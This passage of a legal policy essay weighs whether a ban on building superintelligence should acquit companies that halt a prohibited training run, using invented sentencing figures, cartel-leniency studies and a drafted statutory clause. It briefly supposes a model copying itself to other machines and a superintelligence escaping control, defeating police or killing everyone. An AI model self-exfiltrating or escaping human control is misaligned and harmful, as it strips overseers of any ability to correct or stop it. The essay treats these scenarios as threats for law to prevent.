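Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan's view in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) would make the defense unnecessary. As Lippke explains, they think a person commits an attempt only when he sets in motion something he believes he can no longer control. They argue that most intentions are conditional, that people change their minds up to the last moment, and that the law should punish what people have done instead of predicting what they will do. A sniper who has not pulled the trigger is therefore not guilty of attempted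 murder, though he may be guilty of creating a risk. Once he fires, he can no longer avoid guilt for the attempt, though remorse might perhaps reduce his sentence.

On this view, the company in the example run has attempted nothing by day 70, as long as its managers believe they can still switch the software off. But they may be wrong. If the model has already copied itself to other machines, they could lose control of it without ever committing an attempt. Lippke also objects that the police could arrest a man who was about to shoot and be unable to charge him with an attempt. He prefers to have the crime of attempt begin earlier, which leaves a buffer before the harm, and to give people within that buffer a chance to prove that they turned back. That arrangement is better for a crime that might be irreversible.

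The argument from blame also has difficulty explaining why the defense should depend on luck. In Indiana in 1979, a man named Smith stabbed his uncle twice in the chest during a drunken quarrel. Moments later, in tears, he dragged his uncle into a car and sped to the hospital. The uncle survived. If he had died, Smith could not have used renunciation, a defense to attempt, against a murder charge, even though he would have done exactly the same things.

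Two AI companies in the same position could both stop training on day 70 for the same honest reason. Years later, an expert finds that one company's model had gained the banned capability on day 65 and the other's had not. The first company has committed the full offense and the second has a defense, but it is hard to see why the first deserves more blame.

### The golden bridge

The argument from incentives looks forward. It has three premises:

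1. A company in the middle of a banned run will compare what happens if it stops with what happens if it goes on.
2. Without a defense, the law gives it little or no reason to stop.
3. Some companies will stop if the law promises to acquit them.

German lawyers call this the golden bridge theory, after a phrase that the criminal law scholar Franz von Liszt made famous in the late nineteenth century. The offender has already crossed into crime, and the law builds him a golden bridge back. The BGH relied on this idea in its 1993 decision about the man who stabbed someone to teach him a lesson.

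This argument does not depend on whether the offender is a good person, and Yaffe considers this a weakness. He argues that someone who stops in order to be acquitted is no better than someone who stops because he expects the police to catch him, and that courts rightly deny the defense to the second person.

The Code distinguishes between stopping to gain an acquittal and stopping because of a new circumstance or obstacle. A company that stops to gain an acquittal can still qualify for the renunciation defense if the defense was already in the statute book when the training run began, because the defense is then neither a new circumstance nor an obstacle.

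Yoram Shachar, who compares Israeli and American law, thinks courts worry too much about the moral quality of the offender's motives. In his view, both countries missed an opportunity to combine harsher penalties for attempt with full exoneration for people who voluntarily stop. He also argues that when courts refuse the defense in cases such as rape and murder, they use the immediate victim as a means of preventing uncertain future crimes. The refusal gives the attacker one less reason to stop, even if it may deter others later.

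Shachar finds that courts strike a better balance when they empathize with the victims, who in his examples include markets, children and judges. A superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten all of them.

### The choice on day 70

The defense can give executives a legal reason to stop a training run, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that attempt and completion both carry 20 years in prison, and that the executives have a 30% chance of conviction whether they stop on day 70 or continue. Their expected sentence is 6 years (30% of 20) either way, so the law gives them no reason to stop. If the defense guarantees acquittal for stopping, the expected sentence for stopping falls to zero.

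A company that stops quietly is probably less likely to attract attention than one that continues for another 30 days. Suppose stopping quietly cuts the chance of conviction to 10%, for an expected sentence of 2 years. The company then has a reason to stop even without a defense, but also a reason to tell nobody.

If the company can claim the defense only by disclosing what it did, and is convicted whenever the defense fails, its expected sentence after disclosure is (1 − *q*) × 20 years, where *q* is the probability that the defense succeeds.

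| Choice on day 70 | Chance of conviction | Expected years in prison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 30% | 6 |
| Stop, with no defense and no lower risk of conviction | 30% | 6 |
| Stop silently, with no defense | 10% | 2 |
| Stop and disclose, with a defense that succeeds 80% of the time | 20% | 4 |
| Stop and disclose, with a defense that succeeds 95% of the time | 5% | 1 |
| Stop and disclose, with a certain defense | 0% | 0 |

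Stopping and disclosing is better for a company than continuing if the defense succeeds more than 70% of the time, but it is better than stopping silently only if the defense succeeds more than 90% of the time. A company whose lawyers put its chances at 80% would do best to stop and say nothing.

The threshold under the Code could be even higher, because the Code does not require anyone who abandons an attempt to report it. A company could stay silent and raise the defense only if prosecutors charged it. If the defense succeeded half the time in such cases, the expected penalty for staying silent would be only 1 year, and disclosure would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to be the better choice.

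A company that stops a run without telling anyone still partly achieves the aim of the golden bridge theory, because the run has stopped. But nobody outside the company would know that the checkpoints exist, so no outsider could make sure they were safe.

### Why equal grading matters

In this example, the offender faces 6 years whether he stops or finishes because attempt and completion carry the same penalty. Yaffe points out that most American jurisdictions punish most attempts less than completed crimes, so an offender can avoid the heavier penalty by stopping, even without a renunciation defense. He says whether the defense persuades any more offenders to stop is an open empirical question.

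That objection is much weaker where attempt and completion carry the same penalties. Section 5.05 of the Code grades an attempt the same as the crime attempted, except for the most serious felonies. The penalties are also the same for most federal crimes, according to the Congressional Research Service. The one-page summary of the Sanders and Casar bill does not distinguish between attempt and completion either. A company that had already committed an attempt under such a law could not reduce its maximum sentence by stopping, so only a defense or a lenient judge could reward it for doing so.

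Under the exception in section 5.05, an attempt to commit a first-degree felony counts as a second-degree felony, which lowers the maximum sentence from life to 10 years. The American Law Institute also drafted an alternative that would let a court set the maximum for a first-degree felony at 20 years. If the sentence were 20 years for completion and 10 for attempt, with a 30% chance of conviction in both cases, the expected sentence would be 6 years for continuing and 3 for stopping. Stopping would therefore reduce the expected sentence by 3 years even without a defense, and by 6 years with a defense that was certain to succeed.

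A state could lose that sentencing gap by putting its AI ban in a separate statute rather than in the Code. Section 6.01(2) treats a felony created outside the Code as third-degree for sentencing, with an ordinary maximum of 5 years. Attempting it is also a third-degree felony. With a 30% chance of conviction and the maximum sentence, the expected prison time would be 1.5 years whether a person stopped or continued.

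A lighter penalty for attempt would not make disclosure more attractive than silence, because a company that has stopped faces the same sentence for attempt whether it confesses and its defense fails or it stays silent and the police catch it later. Cutting the penalty to 10 years would reduce the expected sentence for silence to 1 year, but disclosure would still be better than silence only if the defense succeeded more than 90% of the time. The cut would, however, make disclosure better than continuing if the defense succeeded more than 40% of the time.

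### Success that no court can punish

These calculations assume that a court could still punish the company after it finished the system. That assumption is reasonable for a bank robbery but questionable for a superintelligence, which, under ControlAI's definition, could defeat the government or the police. Whoever controlled such a system might have little reason to fear punishment.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that finishing the system would put the executives beyond the reach of any court. The 30% chance of conviction then applies only in the other half of cases, so continuing carries an expected sentence of 3 years instead of 6. If the penalties are equal and there is no defense, the expected sentence for stopping openly is still 6 years, twice as long as for continuing.

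If the chance of escaping punishment is 80%, the expected punishment for continuing is only 1.2 years, compared with 2 years for stopping silently, so even a company that could hide its attempt quite well would be legally better off finishing the crime.

Yaffe argues that it is illegitimate to punish a failed attempt more heavily than it would have deserved had it succeeded. A ban with equal maximum sentences for attempts and completed crimes formally complies with that rule, but the executives would care about the sentence they could expect to serve. His objection that offenders can already avoid a heavier penalty by stopping would fail because the completed crime would carry the lighter expected penalty.

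Treason raises the same problem because plotters who succeed may control the courts. Germany addresses this with its rule on active repentance. A superintelligence ban has at least as much reason to impose liability early and excuse those who stop.

The danger that executives who develop a superintelligence will escape punishment is easy to exaggerate, however. A model could meet the legal definition of superintelligence while stored on a disk in a building that inspectors could still enter. Developing such a model is also different from using it to defeat the police. If nobody could control the system, it might kill everyone, including the executives, before any trial. Executives who believed that would have a much stronger reason to stop than the threat of punishment.

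A renunciation defense is therefore most useful for executives who think they could control the system but are wavering for other reasons. It removes the penalty for stopping but does little to offset what they expect to gain by finishing. If executives who continue have an 80% chance of going unpunished, guaranteed acquittal for stopping reduces their expected sentence by only 1.2 years. That might not persuade someone who expects to own the most powerful technology in history.

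### Would executives know, and would they care?

The usual objection to the golden bridge argument is that offenders do not know the defense exists. Utset (2013), in *Inchoate Crimes Revisited*, raises a broader doubt, arguing that offenders focus on the most noticeable features of a crime and often overlook complicated rules. He adds that they give too much weight to immediate rewards and predict badly how they will feel later.

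The objection that people won't know about the defense is weak for an AI company, because its lawyers would have read the ban. They could explain it to the board before the training run starts, which raises the separate worry that the defense would make starting less legally risky. Individual engineers are less likely to know about the defense, especially if they are afraid to ask the company's lawyers.

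The preference for immediate rewards is a bigger problem. On day 70, the losses from stopping are immediate, while a trial might be years away. The company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars, a rival may be close behind, and the executives may own shares that will fall when the news comes out. Utset was writing about offenders in general and did not study executives, but executives can also give too much weight to the short term.

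Executives may discount the prospect of acquittal as heavily as the prospect of prison, because both are years away. A promise that took effect quickly, such as a formal assurance from prosecutors within days, would probably influence them more than a defense they could raise only at trial.

Uncertainty weakens the incentive further. The company's lawyers could not be sure that a jury would find the decision voluntary and final, or that the crime was still incomplete on day 70. Few careful lawyers would put the defense's chance of success above 90%. In the invented example, the lawyers would have to advise the executives to stop quietly, even if the executives wanted to call the regulator.

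## Whether the defense makes starting cheaper, and how a statute could respond

A company's lawyers can do the same calculation before day 1, when the company is deciding whether to start the run. A defense for stopping makes starting less risky for the executives, because they know they can claim it if they stop later.

In the invented example, executives who start a banned run face a 30% chance of 20 years in prison, or an expected sentence of 6 years. If they think there is a 50% chance that they will stop voluntarily, and the defense is certain to succeed if they do, the expected sentence for starting falls to 3 years. If they put the chance of stopping at 75%, it falls to 1.5 years.

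### The loophole

A company that wanted to exploit the defense could proceed like this:

1. Start a run that may produce the banned system.
2. Test the model along the way and learn which training methods work.
3. Stop when the tests suggest that the prohibited capability is close.
4. Claim the defense and keep the checkpoints.
5. Use what it has learned to start a better run, and stop that one closer to the line.

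Under the Model Penal Code, a company that intends from the start to stop a training run and try again later has no renunciation defense, because it has only postponed the crime. But a board could stop a run in March with no intention of trying again, and a new board could decide in November to start another. The company would keep its defense for the first run, and the second run would benefit from what it learned in the first.

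Even without the defense, a company that always meant to stop short of the prohibited capability would not be guilty of attempt, because it never had the purpose of creating the banned system. To keep companies from approaching that capability, a legislature needs an offense based on conduct, such as exceeding a limit on computing power. The defense matters most to an undecided company that plans to finish the run if the tests look good and stop if they don't.

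### The American Law Institute's reply

In its commentary on section 5.01, the American Law Institute concedes that people may be readier to take the first steps toward a crime if they can undo them without being punished, but it does not regard this as a serious problem. Nobody can count on the defense, because the police may interrupt them before they stop. The defense also encourages only people who already doubt their plans, and those people were not very likely to finish.

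How reassuring the risk of interruption is depends on its size. Suppose that a raid before day 70 always leads to conviction and a 20-year sentence, and that a company that reaches day 70 has an even chance of stopping. The table shows the expected sentence for starting the run.

| Chance of a raid before day 70 | Without the defense | With a certain defense | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
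| 0% | 6 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| 10% | 7.4 years | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 10.2 years | 8.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 13 years | 11.5 years | 1.5 years |

The defense lowers the expected penalty for starting in every row, but inspections can more than offset this. With a 30% chance of a raid, the expected penalty is 8.1 years even with the defense, compared with 6 years with no defense and no chance of a raid. A government worried about the loophole might therefore do better to hire inspectors than to abolish the defense. Section 12(10) of ControlAI's draft for the UK would help by requiring suppliers of computing power to report any customer they know or suspect is using it for an offense under the act.

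The Institute's point about doubt is much less convincing for an AI company. A burglar with doubts is probably nervous and may well go home, but a company may have doubts because it is well managed, with a board that reviews every large project at fixed dates and cancels the bad ones. Such a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run it thought it had only an even chance of finishing, and an even chance of finishing a superintelligence is far too high to dismiss.

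### Unfinished work that pays

An abandonment defense could encourage developers to start an unlawful training run, because even a half-finished run can be worth a great deal. The defense doesn't encourage burglary in the same way, since a burglar who turns back at the window goes home with nothing.

At the hypothetical price of $6.7 million a day, a company that stops on day 70 has spent about $467 million. Suppose the day-70 checkpoint and the training methods are worth $600 million to its lawful products. The company is then $133 million ahead, and the defense removes the legal risk of those 70 days of training. The Institute's reply does not address a defendant who profits from stopping.

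If the company had to surrender the checkpoints and everything derived from them, it would keep only what its engineers remember. If that knowledge is worth $100 million, the company has lost $367 million on the run. A statute can therefore make the loophole a bad investment without taking back every benefit, as long as what remains is worth less than the $467 million the run cost. Surrender would not be enough if the knowledge alone were worth more than that, which is possible for a method that makes every later model cheaper to train.

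In *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, Shavell (1990) explains that people will refrain from an act if the punishment they expect outweighs what they could gain from it. In his view, punishing attempts is worthwhile because it raises the chance of punishment at less expense than catching more of the people who do harm. Acquitting a company that stops gives up some of that deterrence, but a surrender requirement can restore part of it by reducing what the company gains.

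The law can also let people who stop a run go free while giving the full sentence to those who are caught first. A company in the middle of a run then has a strong reason to stop before inspectors arrive. This only works if courts can tell the two groups apart, which is difficult when, for example, an inspector phones on the morning the board votes on whether to stop.

Mungan (2015), in *Wrongful convictions and the punishment of attempts*, argues that the law should punish attempts less often than earlier economists suggested, and typically less severely than completed crimes, because in his models punishing attempts increases the risk of convicting innocent people. That risk would be serious under a superintelligence ban, because a lawful commercial run and a criminal one can look alike and the tests are unreliable. But a company that finishes may be beyond the reach of any court, so the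 attempt may be the only thing a court can punish. That is a reason to keep heavy penalties for companies that carry on and to protect those that stop.

The most important measure is how many companies finish a banned run. Suppose that without a defense, ten companies start and two stop, so eight finish. With a defense, fourteen start and half stop, so seven finish. The defense has led four more companies to start but has still prevented one banned system. If it had led ten more to start and half had still stopped, ten would have finished and the defense would have done harm. Nobody has real figures for AI companies.

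### Evidence from price-fixing cartels

The closest evidence comes from competition law. Companies in a cartel secretly agree to fix prices, and many governments offer leniency to a member that confesses. In 1993 the US Justice Department greatly expanded its leniency program. The first company to report a cartel before an investigation begins can avoid prosecution, and so can its employees if they admit their part and cooperate.

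Economists had the same worry about leniency programs that critics have about renunciation. In *Leniency Programs and Cartel Prosecution*, Motta and Polo (2003) modeled leniency as helping the authorities catch cartels but also reducing the expected cost of joining one. They concluded that the first effect outweighs the second when the authority has limited resources, and that companies should be eligible for reduced fines even after an investigation has begun. An AI regulator that could watch every large data center would need leniency less than one that relied on tips.

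Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used 20 years of American cartel charges to study what happened after the 1993 change. The number of cartels discovered rose soon afterwards and then fell below its earlier level, as expected if leniency first exposes existing cartels and then discourages new ones. He estimated that leniency raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%. Nobody can count the cartels that were never caught, so these estimates depend on his model of how cartels behave.

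Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the researchers can see every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012), pairs of people repeatedly set prices in an artificial market and could agree to collude. Leniency deterred more cartels than fines alone, but the cartels that still formed were more stable. Paying people to report brought prices down to the competitive level.

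A later experiment by the same group, *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), helps explain why leniency works. When the first to report received immunity, a high fine deterred collusion even if the authorities had no chance of detecting it. People stayed out of cartels mainly because they feared their partners would report them.

The comparison with a training run is also weakest here, because a company training alone has no partner to distrust. Its engineers and the owner of its data center could report it, but they would need their own protection. In a joint project, such as the example run, each partner could fear that the other would confess first, so leniency might work much as it does for cartels.

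Cartel leniency also differs from renunciation in that a cartel member has to confess to get immunity, while the Code lets a company renounce an attempt in secret. Damages can repay a cartel's overcharges, but no one can recall a superintelligence that escapes. Some companies also respond to tougher enforcement by getting the same advantage legally. Dong, Massa and Žaldokas (2019), in *The Effects of Global Leniency Programs on Margins and Mergers*, studied the spread of leniency laws across 63 countries between 1990 and 2012. Profit margins fell, which suggests less collusion, but companies also merged more. An AI company might similarly move its work to a country without a ban.

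The cartel studies therefore give some reason to think that leniency can deter more wrongdoing than it encourages, but only for a defense that requires disclosure.

### Leniency in the British draft

ControlAI's draft has four provisions that might help someone who stops a training run, but none gives the executives in the example a clear reason to stop theirs.

Under section 17(4), judges must consider the offender's steps to reduce the risk, cooperation with the authorities, role, control over the work and seniority at sentencing. Seniority will probably count against an offender, so the people best placed to stop a run can expect the longest starting sentences. The subsection sets no requirements for when or why the offender acted, so an executive who halts the run after inspectors arrive could ask for some credit, as could one who halted it a month earlier out of conscience.

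The draft does not specify how much credit either would get. English defendants who plead guilty at the first opportunity can normally expect a third off their sentence, and specifying a similar reduction for stopping would be much more useful to a company's lawyers. As it stands, section 17(4) does little to weaken the deterrent to starting, because the maximum sentence is still life, but it also gives a company little reason to stop.

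Section 22(2), the defense for individuals who took part unknowingly, might protect an engineer who leaves on the day she learns the truth, but it gives her no reason to tell anyone.

Section 23, on self-reporting, could help a careful company that got an alarming result by accident, but not one that set out to build the system. Its reduction for informing on someone else resembles cartel leniency, but the draft does not limit it to the first informer or require the informer to stop. A company could report its partner on day 50 and ask for a reduction while continuing its own training.

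The act would come into force three months after royal assent, but the government would have six months from royal assent to make the self-reporting regulations. For up to three months, developing superintelligence could therefore be a crime with no scheme for reporting an accident.

Section 24, on whistleblowers, appears to contain a drafting mistake. It requires immunity from prosecution "under this Part" for people who report in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. Section 24 is in Part 4, the enforcement part, but the offense of developing superintelligence is in Part 2 and the offense covering automated AI research is in Part 3. Read literally, the immunity covers offenses such as hiding information or obstructing an inspector, but an engineer who reports a banned run could still be prosecuted for working on it.

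Her lawyer could reply that Part 4 sets the penalties for Part 2 offenses, and that the section's stated purpose is to remove the fear of prosecution. But she should not have to rely on that argument when the maximum sentence is life. Changing "this Part" to "this Act" would solve the problem.

### Leniency from American prosecutors

Without an abandonment defense in the federal courts, a U.S. company would have to seek leniency from prosecutors. The Justice Department's Criminal Division has a written policy, revised in May 2025, on companies that report their own crimes.

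Under the 2025 terms, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports misconduct, cooperates fully and puts things right promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must give up its profits from the crime. It must also report reasonably promptly, and before exposure or a government investigation is imminent. A company that falls just short can usually expect an agreement not to prosecute and a smaller fine.

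This promise would be valuable to a company facing the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders and Casar bill. It requires disclosure and takes away profits, which the Code's defense does not. But it fits a training run badly for several reasons.

The policy protects companies but not their executives. To cooperate fully, a company must disclose what it knows about the individuals involved, so the executives who decide to report the run on day 70 would be giving prosecutors evidence against themselves. The Antitrust Division's cartel program avoids this by protecting cooperating employees too, and a superintelligence ban with 20-year sentences would need to do the same.

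Prosecutors could also treat an attempt to build superintelligence as serious enough to be an aggravating circumstance. They would then have discretion to charge the company even if it did everything else right. A report also does not count as voluntary if the company already had a duty to make it. If Congress required companies to report every dangerous test result, a company that obeyed could lose the benefit of the policy.

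The Department can change the policy without Congress, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court, so executives who need an answer within days would want a firmer assurance.

### Comparing the designs

A legislature can adopt a rule between a full defense and no defense. The table shows how seven possible rules would affect a company's decisions.

| Rule | Starting | Stopping | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
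| Full defense, as in the Code | Cheaper | Strong reason to stop, but little reason to stop early | No reason to disclose |
| Reduced sentence | Slightly cheaper | Weaker reason to stop | Attractive only if the sentence is very short |
| Deadline for stopping | Cheaper only for companies that can react quickly | Strong reason until the deadline, none afterwards | No direct effect |
| Disclosure as a condition | Less attractive than under a full defense | Some companies may stop silently | Strong reason if the law protects the confession |
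| Surrender of checkpoints and gains | Much less profitable | More expensive | Gives the company something to hide |
| One use only | Little help to repeat offenders | No reason to stop the second time | No reason to disclose the second time |
| Leniency from prosecutors | Little effect | Weak reason for executives | Useful to companies, risky for executives |

In *Criminal Attempts*, Yaffe prefers a reduced sentence to an acquittal, but a modest reduction would do little to persuade AI companies to come forward. In the invented example, executives who stop silently have a 10% chance of a 20-year sentence, or an expected sentence of 2 years. If disclosure makes conviction certain, confessing is worthwhile only if the reduced sentence is below 2 years. Even one year might be too much, because the first year in prison can end an executive's career and damage his reputation, so he may prefer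 a small chance of 20 years to the certainty of one.

A statute could limit the defense to companies that stop before a deadline. Under a full defense with no deadline, a company that stops on day 99 gets the same acquittal as one that stops on day 1. By waiting, it risks that inspectors will arrive or the model will become dangerous, but an optimistic board could discount both risks. The deadline should run from a warning rather than a fixed date, because nobody knows in advance when the model will become dangerous. Companies would then be tempted to avoid tests that might produce a warning, so the legislature would have to require tests at set intervals and start the deadline period when a company skips one.

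A company has nothing to gain by stopping once a strict deadline has passed or once it has used up its only chance to claim the defense. In both cases, the law should still offer the company a shorter sentence if it stops.

Disclosure has the opposite problem. Under the earlier figures, a company's lawyers would recommend confessing only if the defense had more than a 90% chance of success, because a company that confessed was certain to be convicted if the defense failed. A statute can lower that threshold by barring prosecutors from using the confession or any evidence it leads them to.

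Suppose that with this protection the chance of conviction after a failed defense returns to 30%. If *q* is the probability that the defense succeeds, the expected sentence for disclosing is (1 − *q*) × 6 years, which is less than the 2 years for stopping silently whenever *q* is above two-thirds. Lawyers who put the defense's chance of success at 80% would now advise the company to call the regulator, because the expected sentence would be 1.2 years. But prosecutors who know about a run may find independent evidence more easily. If that raised the chance of conviction to 50%, *q* would have to be above 80% for disclosing to carry the shorter expected sentence.

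Requiring a company to surrender its checkpoint is the best answer to the loophole, but it discourages disclosure. A company that confesses loses a checkpoint that may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which it could have kept by stopping silently. Shareholders might prefer silence, but the executives make the decision, and they are the ones facing prison. A duty on data centers to report suspicious runs would also make silence less attractive. If it doubled the chance of conviction after a silent stop to 20%, the expected sentence would be 4 years.

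### A model clause

The following clause combines these rules. "The Agency" is whichever regulator enforces the ban.

> **Stopping a prohibited training run**
>
> (1) A court must not convict a person of an offense under this Act, including attempt or conspiracy, for taking part in a training run if the person, before learning of any investigation of the run:
>
> (a) halted it no later than 72 hours after the first warning result;
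>
> (b) reported it to the Agency within 24 hours of halting it, and identified every participant and every copy of the model known to them;
>
> (c) surrendered all weights from the run, anything derived from them, and any profit; and
>
> (d) promised in writing not to take part in developing a prohibited system.
>
> (2) A person who lacks the power to meet a condition in paragraph (1)(a) or (1)(c) satisfies it by promptly doing everything they lawfully can to bring it about.
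>
> (3) If a person meets the other conditions but halted the run too late, or has relied on subsection (1) before, the maximum sentence is one year, which the court may suspend. If the person had already learned of an investigation, the maximum is five years. A company in either position may be fined but not dissolved.
>
> (4) A warning result is a test result that would lead a reasonable developer to suspect that the model has, or will soon have, a prohibited capability. For a developer that skips a required test, the 72 hours begin when the test was due.
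>
> (5) The Agency must decide within 14 days whether a person qualifies, and a decision in the person's favor binds prosecutors. Prosecutors must not use the report, the surrendered material or evidence derived from either against the person, except to prove that the report was false or incomplete.
>
> (6) A company knows whatever its directors and senior officers know.
>
> (7) A person who breaks the promise in paragraph (1)(d) loses the protection of this section, including subsection (5).

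The clause does not mention voluntariness. A company qualifies for full protection if it acted before learning of an investigation, whatever its other motives, so a court does not have to decide whether the directors feared the model or the regulator more. The written promise partly serves the same purpose as the Code's requirement of complete renunciation. A court can more easily check whether a company broke a promise than determine what its board privately intended.

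### The clause and the example run

In the example run, the test on day 60 gives a warning result, so the company has until day 63 to stop. It stops on day 70, a week late. If it then reports the run, surrenders the checkpoints and makes the promise, its executives face at most a year in prison, possibly suspended, and the company pays a fine. Stopping in time would have been better for them, but they still have a reason to stop on day 70 rather than day 100.

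If the company had halted on day 62 and met the other conditions, nobody who qualified could be convicted. That would still be true if an expert later found the prohibited capability in the day-45 checkpoint, because the clause covers the completed offense and the deadline depends on what the company had reason to suspect. It would also be true if the test result turned out to be a false alarm.

The partner has to qualify for the defense separately. If the partner has a copy of the checkpoint and wants to continue, the company can qualify by reporting the partner and the copy, even if the authorities are too slow to stop the partner, whereas the Code would leave the company guilty of conspiracy. The partner has to report before it learns of an investigation, and the company's report may start one. Each therefore has a reason to confess first, which is how leniency seems to deter cartels.

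An engineer who learns of the test result on day 60 and reports the run the next day can qualify under subsection (2), even though she cannot halt the run or surrender the weights. She would also have to do what she could inside the company, such as asking her manager to stop the run.

The chief executive who secretly took an inspector's call on day 69 knew of the investigation, so his maximum sentence is five years, and subsection (6) treats the company the same way. The directors who knew nothing of the call keep the one-year limit. Five years is a large concession to someone who stopped only because he was about to be caught, and it weakens the Institute's argument that interruption deters people from starting. But without it, a chief executive who learned of an investigation on day 69 would have no legal reason to halt the run before the inspectors did.

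If the company signs the promise in March and opens "Project Birch" in November, prosecutors can charge it for both runs and use its own report as evidence. It has also lost the day-70 checkpoint, so the new project has to repeat 70 days of training, which makes the fifth step of the loophole expensive.

The clause cannot take away what engineers remember from a run, so a company that expected to learn something worth more than $467 million could still profit by starting the run, stopping in time and surrendering everything it had to surrender. The legislature could respond by barring a company that uses the clause from all large training runs for a year, which would give its rivals time to catch up. But the ban would also be a severe penalty for coming forward, and some companies would stop without reporting the run to avoid it.
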